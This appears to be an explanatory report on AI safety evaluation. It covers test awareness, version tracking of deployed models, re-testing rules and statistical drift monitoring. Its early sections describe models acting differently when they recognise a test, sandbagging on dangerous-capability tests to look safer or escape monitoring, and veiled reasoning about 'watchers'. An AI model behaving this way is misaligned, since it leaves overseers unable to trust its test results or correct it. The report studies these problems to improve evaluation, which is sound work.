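Other work supports the idea that a model's behaviour depends on the purpose it attributes to a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined responses in which Qwen3-32B wrote that it might be being tested. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the test was about its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the test was about its limits.

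In an extreme case at Anthropic, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI concluded in *How we measure alignment* that evaluation awareness can make the company overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in use. OpenAI still considers the test useful for comparing models, because those that scored better on it also tended to do better in use. However, the gap between test results and behaviour in use varies enough between models to reverse some comparisons. If one model's test result is 10.2 points too low and another's is 37.4 points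 too low, the first could score as much as 27 points higher in the test and still do worse in use.

### Anthropic's account of the problem

In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that its measurements may underestimate how consistently models recognise tests, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026). That would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. Anthropic is similarly cautious about monitoring, because a model that understands how people watch it may be able to exploit the gaps.

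The report also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In a test of dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, sandbagging would make the model look less dangerous than it is. A model might do this because someone instructed it to, to improve its chances of release, or to reduce the monitoring it faces. It might also underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly.

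Anthropic has responded by basing test scenarios on real internal transcripts and running them on realistic infrastructure. It also intends to keep safety arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring after release.

It is harder to say how much less weight a reader should give these results. As cheema objects, the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Suppose the model failed in 2% of the transcripts where it recognised the test and 10% of the others. An increase from 32% to 43% in the share of transcripts with recognition would then lower the reported failure rate by about 0.9 percentage points. If the two failure rates were swapped, the same increase would raise the reported rate by that amount.

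### What stated suspicion can show

The simplest check is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. A developer can then calculate the failure rate with and without the answers that contain such remarks. This check misses cases where the model recognises the test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

In the example with 80% recognition, suppose that the model mentions the test half the times it recognises it. Discarding those answers leaves 60% of the total, and two-thirds of what remains still comes from silent recognition. The failure rate among the remaining answers is

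(40% × 2% + 20% × 10%)/60% ≈ 4.7%,

which is only slightly closer to the actual 10% than the original 3.6%.

Some evidence suggests that models often recognise tests without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it surveyed, and warns that monitoring outputs will systematically miss awareness that models act on but don't express. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos behaved as though it had recognised a test, even though its reasoning showed no trace of this.

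If a model says less often that it suspects a test, the change is hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests, which tempts a model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of o3's ability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about the test.

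The wording of a model's reasoning can also be misleading. During training, o3 increasingly used terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, and the researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice. Some companies show outsiders only summaries of the reasoning, or none of it. A low rate of stated suspicion in one test doesn't mean the rate will be low in another. *SayDo* found a rate of 19% in single-turn attempts but only 6% in attempts where the model controlled a robot step by step.

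Asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested doesn't reliably show whether it recognised the test while answering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model may identify a transcript as a test only when asked. The question itself can reveal that the transcript is a test.

Researchers can use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to look for cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. But they usually train probes on prompts or reasoning that openly mention a test, so a probe may miss recognition that takes another form. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to leave a marker in its answers when it judges a prompt to be a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Researchers can use the marker to check which cases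 a probe missed, though only for a model with this special training.

### Matched cases and tests built from real transcripts

A matched comparison like Hsu and Arnesen's measures behaviour directly, so it can pick up the effect of silent recognition. But it can't separate that effect from the effects of other differences between the cases. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* notes that a model may believe a test is real and still act differently after release because the test represented its eventual job badly. Other differences can also hide the effect of recognition. If recognition lowers the failure rate by eight points and harder test cases raise it by eight, the comparison shows no gap.

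Repeating the comparison for each version would make it more informative, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap. In the worked example, the reported rate is 1.6 points below the actual rate for the old version and 6.4 points below it for the new one. If the test cases are harder or easier than the real ones by the same amount for both versions, that difference can't explain why the gap widened. Repeating the comparison requires similar real cases for each version, which are scarce for rare failures and don't exist before a release.

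Building tests from real transcripts removes many of the artificial details that let a model recognise a test. Williams and colleagues found that, unlike traditional tests, their replayed ChatGPT conversations produced rates of test detection and metagaming close to those in real use. However, models may also recognise a test without showing any detectable sign of it, and the rates of this could still differ between replayed conversations and real use.

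Agents are harder to test this way because they need live tools. OpenAI uses a second model to imitate the tools' responses, giving it a copy of the user's code and a record of the original session. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the imitated responses can still reveal the simulation, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as simulated.

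*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that editing prompts to remove telltale features works less well on larger models, which rely more on context than on format to recognise a test. A developer that showed its test was realistic for an old version therefore has to check again for the new one, even if the test hasn't changed.

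## Which version a published result describes, and when to test again

A safety result is useful to outsiders only if they can tell which version of a system it describes and whether that version is still in use. Silent updates, which change behaviour without public disclosure, make both hard to determine. Abraham and Bucknall score an update as silent unless a disclosure links the change to a named version and a date.

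The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows why the version and date matter. The product kept the name GPT-4o throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that users couldn't tell which version they had. Researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

### From a published result to the running service

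A chain of custody is checkable evidence that the system in use is the one a published evaluation describes. An outsider who wanted to establish it would need three things:

1. The safety report names a snapshot that customers can request, not just a product family.
2. The provider still offers that snapshot, so that the outsider can repeat the test.
3. Something other than the provider's word shows that requests to that name reach the system the provider tested.

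Suppose a report gives a failure rate of 2% and an outsider who repeats the test gets 5%, a difference too large to be chance. If all three conditions hold and the report describes the method fully, the published figure is probably wrong. Otherwise the system may have changed, and the outsider cannot tell whether it has. Ristea and Mavroudis call such a result "unbound". It may be true of the version the developer tested, but nobody can find that version to check.

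For ordinary software, a public notice of a security flaw lists the affected versions, and users can identify their own version by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if any part of the file does. This requires a copy of the program, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have because they only send requests to a program on someone else's machines.

### Two audits of what providers disclose

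Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven companies that host other developers' models. They used public documents and ordinary access to each company's API, the interface other programs use to send requests to a model.

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in the API | 9 |
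| Safety figures | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| Documented snapshots that customers can keep requesting | 5 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety report that names the snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to check that the API serves the version in the report | 0 |

Most of these companies publish safety results that readers can't connect to a specific version of the product. For example, the GPT-5 system card gives safety scores by category for several variants, such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't identify which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor can't be sure of testing the same one.

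Anthropic comes closest to meeting the first condition. Its recent model names refer to fixed snapshots, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some of the card's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. These give a useful, cautious estimate of what the model could do, but they don't describe the released version.

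DeepSeek recorded the ten releases behind the alias deepseek-chat in its release notes, but a test result that gives only that name and no date could describe any of them. A company that built a product on the alias would have moved to each new release automatically, and its own safety tests would have gone out of date each time.

People who use a chatbot directly have even less information. Seven of the nine developers run both an API and a chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. None of the nine ties its content policy to particular model versions, although a policy change can alter what counts as a failure.

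Providers also retire snapshots. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it for another 143 days. An outsider can sometimes repeat an old test through another host, but that host may run the model differently. For instance, Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so a lower failure rate on Azure could come entirely from the filters.

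One person scored all nine developers and seven hosts. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. The zeros are more reliable than the totals because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples. Still, a zero means only that they found no public evidence. A developer may well have internal records that link every test to a version, and may show them to a regulator.

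*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reached the same conclusion. It reviewed the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts and found no complete chain of custody. This agreement adds some confidence in the conclusion for public documents, but not for internal records.

The ICML audit also includes four small tests of live systems. They covered answers that steer a user away from a harmful request without refusing it, differences between services that offer DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one service, and changes over 30 days under settings meant to suppress random variation. Behaviour could vary in all four respects. The comparisons between services and over time are most relevant to the chain of custody. The language comparison is less relevant because a single unchanged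 version can behave differently in two languages. Even for differences between services or over time, the audit couldn't attribute them to the model, the filters or anything else, because there was no public record of what each service was running.

### Whether a dated name refers to one system

A snapshot's name may fix the model's weights but not the rest of the system. Ristea and Mavroudis investigated this using the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI returned with each answer and described as identifying the configuration that produced it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent 11,600 requests to each of six model names, two aliases and four dated snapshots. They used the same prompt, settings and account throughout, so any variation in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI.

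If each model name had led to a single configuration, it would have returned a single fingerprint. The most stable name, the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different fingerprints. The dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 returned 163, and its alias returned 223. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under any name.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even dated model names are not stable enough to attach a safety claim to. The data are evidence that the configuration varied, but they don't establish that safety changed. OpenAI has not published exactly what a fingerprint covers, and many of the differences could come from machines or software builds that give practically identical answers.

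The pattern of overlaps supports this milder reading. The GPT-4o alias shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which it pointed to according to OpenAI's documentation. The May and November snapshots shared none with any other name. One would expect this if each dated name led to its own fixed weights, running on changing machines and software. The pattern doesn't prove that the weights were fixed. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

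Some informal evidence also suggests that safety behaviour can differ under the same version name. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared two routes to a model with the same version string. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged system prompt, while no refusal on the other route did. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and a customer can't tell which.

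### What a hash can fix and what it leaves out

Some companies already provide parts of what is missing. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the host Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash with a test result and request the same version a year later. Another host, Together AI, publishes the numerical precision it uses for each model. It runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision.

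A hash from a remote service is weaker evidence than a hash of a file on one's own computer. The customer can't calculate it independently, so it remains the host's claim about what it is running. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a stronger method called attestation:

1. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that is designed so that even the machine's operator can't tamper with what runs there.
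2. When the model starts, the hardware records a code for the exact weights and serving configuration.
3. The environment signs every answer with a key tied to that record.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the record with the one in the safety report, without ever seeing the weights.

Any change to the recorded configuration would produce a different record. However, the provider must set up the method honestly, and a provider that controlled the whole attestation process could cheat. The method also needs special hardware and a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI services. Customers can't introduce it on their own, but they can look for changes in the model's answers. This is less conclusive but doesn't require the provider's cooperation.

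Both methods cover only what the provider includes in the hash or the record. A hash of the weights does not change when a developer rewrites the system prompt, loosens a safety classifier or sends more requests to a cheaper model. These changes can matter a great deal, as shown by the policy OpenAI added to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt.

The other parts of a system can have fixed versions too. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (2025) describes a set of safety filters in which no component changes once in use. An update adds a new version alongside the old ones, and a central program routes each customer's requests to a particular version. Engineers can therefore test a new filter on live traffic without affecting customers, and can switch back immediately if it performs badly. A developer that managed its prompts and routing rules in the same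 way could list the version of every part in its safety report and publish one hash for the whole list.

Such a hash would change very often. If a developer is trying out two system prompts while three versions of a filter and four software builds are in use, there are 24 possible combinations, each with its own hash. Most of the differences between them will have no effect on safety. The hash shows that something has changed, but the developer still has to decide whether the change calls for a new test.

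### Three kinds of trigger

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining it. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

- The capability trigger applies when a change moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or gives the model a new dangerous ability. The developer has to repeat the full evaluation.
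- The drift trigger applies when answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount. The developer has to update its documentation.
- The component trigger applies to any change in the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces for the model). The developer has to disclose the change within a fixed period, whatever its effect.

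Abraham and Bucknall offer their threshold numbers only as illustrations. A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows whether an update meets the capability or drift trigger until someone has measured the change, so the proposal implies at least a short test after every update. Developers could also tune their systems to the reference prompts, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting approved outsiders use secret ones.

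The component trigger avoids these problems but requires only disclosure. Its list also doesn't include the weights, so light retraining that stayed below the other two thresholds might not require any disclosure.

*RADE* gives a simple measure that could serve as a drift trigger. Let g(x) be the type of outcome that a version chooses for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. The drift between two versions is then

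D = the share of requests for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x).

Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the new version answers 30 that the old one refused and refuses 20 that the old one answered. Fifty responses have changed, so D is 5%, although the overall refusal rate fell by only one percentage point. Those 50 responses are the ones to inspect, though they are not necessarily failures.

However, D ignores the content of the answers when both versions answer a request. The GPT-4o update made answers more flattering without necessarily changing whether the model answered, so D might have stayed close to zero. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the correctness of answers separately. Random variation can also make D positive when nothing has changed, so the developer needs to compare it with the value of D between two runs of the old version.

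### Duties in the European Union

The European Union's main detailed rules are in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act. Signatories commit to keeping their model documentation up to date. Developers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risks". The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

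The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires these developers to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined that explanation. Examples include further training, access to more tools, more computing power per answer and serious incidents.

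If the developer makes a deliberate change that calls for an updated report, it has to finish the report and a full risk assessment before it releases the change, though it can reuse any part of the old assessment that still holds. The updated report needs a version number, a date and a description of what changed and why. For its most capable models, the developer also has to update the report at least every six months. It can skip a six-month update if the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an approved reference model.

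The Code requires the report to include the system prompt and describe the safeguards on each version, so it covers more than the weights. The Code also requires shorter tests at points the developer sets in advance, for example after a certain time or amount of training. But the developer is the first to decide whether a change is material. An update that made a chatbot worse at handling one kind of everyday request could leave the systemic risks acceptable and so require no new assessment.

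The AI Office may also learn things that the public doesn't, because developers can send it the report through a secure channel instead of publishing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the underlying rules, including by requesting information or recalling a model.

### Change plans for medical devices

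American rules for medical software let a developer and a regulator agree on how to test a software change before it is made. Normally, a manufacturer has to submit a new application when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. A predetermined change control plan lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise some of these changes in advance.

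The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review, as Jha notes in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's caveat that its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable duties.

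The three approaches would treat the same changes to a system differently:

| Change | Abraham and Bucknall's triggers | EU Code | FDA plan, for a medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded system prompt | Disclosure, and a full test if refusals shift significantly | New assessment if the change materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable | No new application if the plan covers it |
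| Further training | Full test if results pass a threshold | New assessment before release if the model changes materially | No new application if the plan covers it |
| New tool | Disclosure, and a full test if it adds a dangerous ability | New assessment before release if it changes what the model can do materially | New application if it is outside the plan and could significantly affect safety |

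The main advantage of the FDA's approach is that the manufacturer has to choose its methods before it sees the results. A chatbot developer could also commit in advance to rules for approving a new prompt, such as comparing it with several earlier versions on fresh test items, and treat any new tool as outside the plan. The approach would still be less reliable for chatbots than for medical devices, because a chatbot has many uses and a plan could easily leave out the failure that an update causes. A program that looks for blocked blood vessels has one purpose, so its manufacturer can list most of the ways it might fail.

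### The cost of testing every change

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that no launch is small. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* supports this caution with theory and experiments. It shows that however well a model does on tests of its visible answers, those tests can't guarantee that it will stay aligned after an update. The paper doesn't show how often ordinary updates do harm, but its result means that a good score for the old version can't replace testing the new one.

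Testing every change can mean rerunning an existing set of prompts, which mostly takes computing time, or looking for new kinds of failure, which takes much more work. OpenAI describes building new evaluations as potentially "time and labor intensive". Relying on existing prompts has a serious weakness, though, as Williams and colleagues warn that traditional evaluations may miss new misbehaviour in a candidate model.

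An invented example shows how a developer could combine full and short tests. Suppose the developer makes 200 changes to a system each year, four of which make it less safe. A full test costs 50 times as much as a short one and detects 90% of harmful changes. The short test detects 70% and wrongly flags 5% of harmless changes.

| Policy | Cost, in short tests | Harmful changes found before release | Found later |
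|---|---|---|---|
| Full test of every change | 10,000 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Short test of every change, full test of those it flags | 830 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The same, plus a full test every month | 1,430 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The last policy finds almost all the harmful changes at about a seventh of the cost of full testing, but roughly one harmful change a year still reaches users and stays in place for up to a month. That may be acceptable if the change makes the system more likely to flatter users, but not if it makes the system more likely to help with weapons. A developer could reserve full testing for changes that might affect the most serious risks.

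The calculation assumes that the tests miss harmful changes independently of each other. If none of them measures sycophancy, they will all miss an increase in it, and testing more often won't help. The monthly test also has to compare the current system with earlier fully tested versions, not with the previous day's, or small declines could accumulate undetected between tests.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have to retest it after changes they don't control. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that they need a procedure for deciding how to respond to a provider's update, as well as software that detects shifts in the model's answers. A fixed snapshot lets them test the new version before they switch, at least until the provider retires the old one.

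Future systems may have no fixed snapshot to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers models that continue to learn as they serve users. Such a programming assistant could behave differently each week without its developer releasing an update. A rule to retest at each release would never prompt a test, so the developer would have to test at set intervals or after a set amount of learning, and save a copy of the model each time so that others could check the result.

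## Tracking behaviour after release

Tests before a release can't catch a bug or a silent update that comes later, so someone has to keep checking the system in use. They need to check separately whether the system has changed, whether it has become less safe, and what caused any decline. Outsiders can often detect a change by sending a service cheap, harmless requests. Finding out whether it has become less safe requires a grader to assess its responses to safety prompts or in real conversations, and tracing the cause usually requires the developer's records.

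### Detecting a change from outside

A model's answers vary from run to run, so an outsider has to compare a set of answers from a reference date with a set from today and judge whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025, does this with whole answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a typical set-up with 25 prompts and answers of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). The method scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which their tokens differ. It then calculates

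difference = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new answers.

If the model has not changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. But whole answers are expensive to collect. Sending the 25 prompts once an hour would cost about $146 a year at the prices Chauvin and colleagues assumed for GPT-4.1.

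Their cheaper alternative uses log probabilities. Before a model outputs a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could choose, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. These reveal much more than the chosen token. If the probability of "Hello" slips from 62% to 58%, the model will still usually answer "Hello", but the log probability will have changed. The test has five steps:

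1. The outsider sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities. Services return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. The outsider repeats this ten times on each date, because the values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same.
3. For each token, the outsider averages the log probability on each date. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the lowest value on that list takes its place.
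4. The test statistic S is the average, over all tokens, of the absolute difference between the two dates.
5. The outsider mixes the 20 replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S, many times over. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 on the first date and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 on the second. The average absolute difference is S = (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.2. If only 3 in 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.2, the p-value is 0.003 and the service has very probably changed.

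Many services don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a website that passes requests to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints (each one model at one provider) that responded returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the chosen token. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens tie as the most likely reply.

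Users can often set a model's temperature, T, which controls how randomly it chooses. If the model's scores for the two leading tokens differ by d, it chooses the leader over the runner-up with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d/T)).

At temperature T = 0.01, two tokens with equal logits (a gap of d = 0) each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An update that shifts d by 0.05 raises one token's chance to 99.3%. On an ordinary prompt with d = 2, the same shift has no visible effect, because the more likely token's chance is practically 100% both before and after. The paper proves a general version of this result for nearly every small change to a model's weights.

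The outsider finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Five of these are then sampled 50 times each as a reference. Each later check samples the five prompts three times each and compares how often the tokens appear. The check uses five prompts because an unchanged model would give the same token all three times on a single prompt one time in four, but would do so on all five only about one time in a thousand.

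Both teams tested their methods on small open models that they had deliberately altered, for example by training them further or deleting some of their weights. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What the service must return | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Answers | $332 | 0.88 |
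| Model equality testing | Answers | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | One token | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The figures for border inputs come from a different set of models and assume 15 requests an hour. The $0.14 pays for only one request an hour, and at that rate it would take ten hours to collect the ten replies for one side of a test. The 95% intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clear advantage is in cost rather than accuracy. Both cheap methods could detect most models after a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less, was harder to detect.

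Another approach compares the style of longer texts. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as sentiment and range of vocabulary. They compared each feature using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The method could tell models apart, but these were mostly different models from OpenAI's older range, which probably differ more than successive versions of one product. A one-token test shows only that something is different, whereas this method can also describe the change, such as a more positive tone.

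### What monitoring of live services has found

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking on 189 endpoints from ten providers, with hourly requests for more than four months. Because they didn't know when real changes had occurred, they used a strict rule for flagging them. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of these appeared at both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

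Open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable, accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, but they also made up most of the endpoints. If the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure are counted as closed, there were about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year for open models and 0.3 for closed ones. The rate for closed models is based on only three changes, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

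The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days in early 2026 and found eight changes. One had some outside confirmation, since it matched the public changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, but the team had chosen cheap endpoints and used a different rule, so this doesn't show that changes had become more frequent.

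A detected change can occur without a decline in safety. At one endpoint, the log probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer. New hardware can also alter the probabilities slightly without making any answer less safe.

Safety can also decline without these methods detecting a change. The answer to the prompt "x" depends on the model's weights and system prompt, so changing either will usually affect it. Loosening a safety filter, or adding a rule that sends dangerous requests to a cheaper model, would probably not. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and answer them from an old version, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out. These methods are therefore most useful as a cheap signal of when to run a safety test.

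### Repeating a fixed set of safety prompts

A probe set is a fixed collection of safety prompts. A developer or outsider sends them to the live service at regular intervals and grades the responses the same way each time. Because the prompts pass through the service's filters and routing, they can reveal changes that the letter "x" would not show.

*RADE* compares versions by the share of items whose outcome changes, and this share can also be tracked from day to day. Suppose two runs of the same 500 prompts on the reference day differ on about 10 items by chance. If today's run differs from the reference on 25, something has probably changed, even if the total number of failures is the same. The reference should stay fixed, as it should when comparing successive versions.

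A small rise in the failure rate produces many slightly bad days and perhaps no very bad one. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the small excesses. If xₜ is the number of failures on day t, then

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k),

and the alarm sounds when Cₜ exceeds a limit h. The allowance k lies between the normal number of failures and the number the developer wants to detect. On normal days xₜ is usually below k, so the sum keeps returning to zero.

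Suppose 500 daily prompts normally produce 10 failures, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 15. It sets k = 12.5 and h = 12. The system then gets worse on day 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, xₜ | 9 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 13 | 17 | 15 |
| Cumulative sum, Cₜ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

The alarm sounds on day 9. The worst day, with 17 failures, was only about 2.2 standard deviations above normal, so a rule based on single extreme days would probably have missed the decline. By a standard approximation, these settings give a false alarm every two or three years and detect a rise to 15 failures a day in five or six days on average. A rise to 12 would take about five weeks to detect. A lower limit would detect declines sooner but cause more false alarms.

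### Tests that allow repeated looks

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If the developer tests the accumulated results up to ten times, stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%, and it rises with more tests.

A sequential test lets the developer check the results as often as it likes while limiting the chance of a false alarm. Let p₀ be the acceptable failure rate and p₁ a higher rate that would be a concern. The developer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by p₁/p₀ after every failure and by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) after every safe answer, and raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. As long as the true failure rate is no higher than p₀, the expected score never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

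With p₀ = 2% and p₁ = 3%, each failure multiplies the score by 1.5 and each safe answer multiplies it by about 0.99. A day with 15 failures in 500 answers multiplies it by about 3, so three such days in a row take it from 1 to about 28, which raises the alarm. A normal day, with 10 failures, multiplies it by about 0.38.

A good record delays detection in a sequential test. After 30 normal days, the score is so close to zero that it would take about a month of bad days to reach 20. CUSUM doesn't have this problem because its sum never falls below zero, but it will eventually produce a false alarm. A developer could start a new sequential test after each known update and run a CUSUM chart continuously to catch declines that begin at an unknown date.

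### Why rare harms need so many samples

Both methods need enough failures to count. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p to q at the 5% significance level, the number of answers needed from each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(q − p)².

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 takes about 2,300 answers per version, while detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000, although the rate doubles in both cases. The larger samples would contain only about 24 failures before the change and 47 after it. At 500 prompts a day, a probe set would need well over a year to collect that many answers from one version.

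Harder prompts produce more failures, so a test that uses them needs fewer answers, but OpenAI's difficult prompts poorly predicted how failures changed in actual use. A large developer can also draw answers from its own traffic, and 235,000 answers is a tiny share of ChatGPT's.

### Sampling real conversations

A developer can estimate a deployed model's failure rate by grading a random sample of real conversations, with identifying information removed. Williams and colleagues wrote the grading instructions for each kind of failure before they looked at the results for GPT-5.4, and applied them to both the forecast and real traffic. Using the same instructions prevents a change of grader from being mistaken for a change in the model.

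Developers still need to measure behaviour after release, even when they have made a careful forecast. Among harmful-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying old conversations through the new model predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a misuse of tools that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2.

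Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can examine. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, API requests and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. A decline confined to any of these would not appear in the estimate. People who deliberately misuse a model may also be more likely to use Temporary Chats, so the sample may understate such misuse.

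OpenAI has published several estimates based on real ChatGPT use. It reported factual errors for GPT-5 in August 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave figures on mental health that October, and the GPT-5.4 system card included a forecast in March 2026.

| Date | Quantity | Estimate | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Answers with at least one major factual error | 4.8% for GPT-5's reasoning model, 22.0% for o3 | Measures accuracy, not safety |
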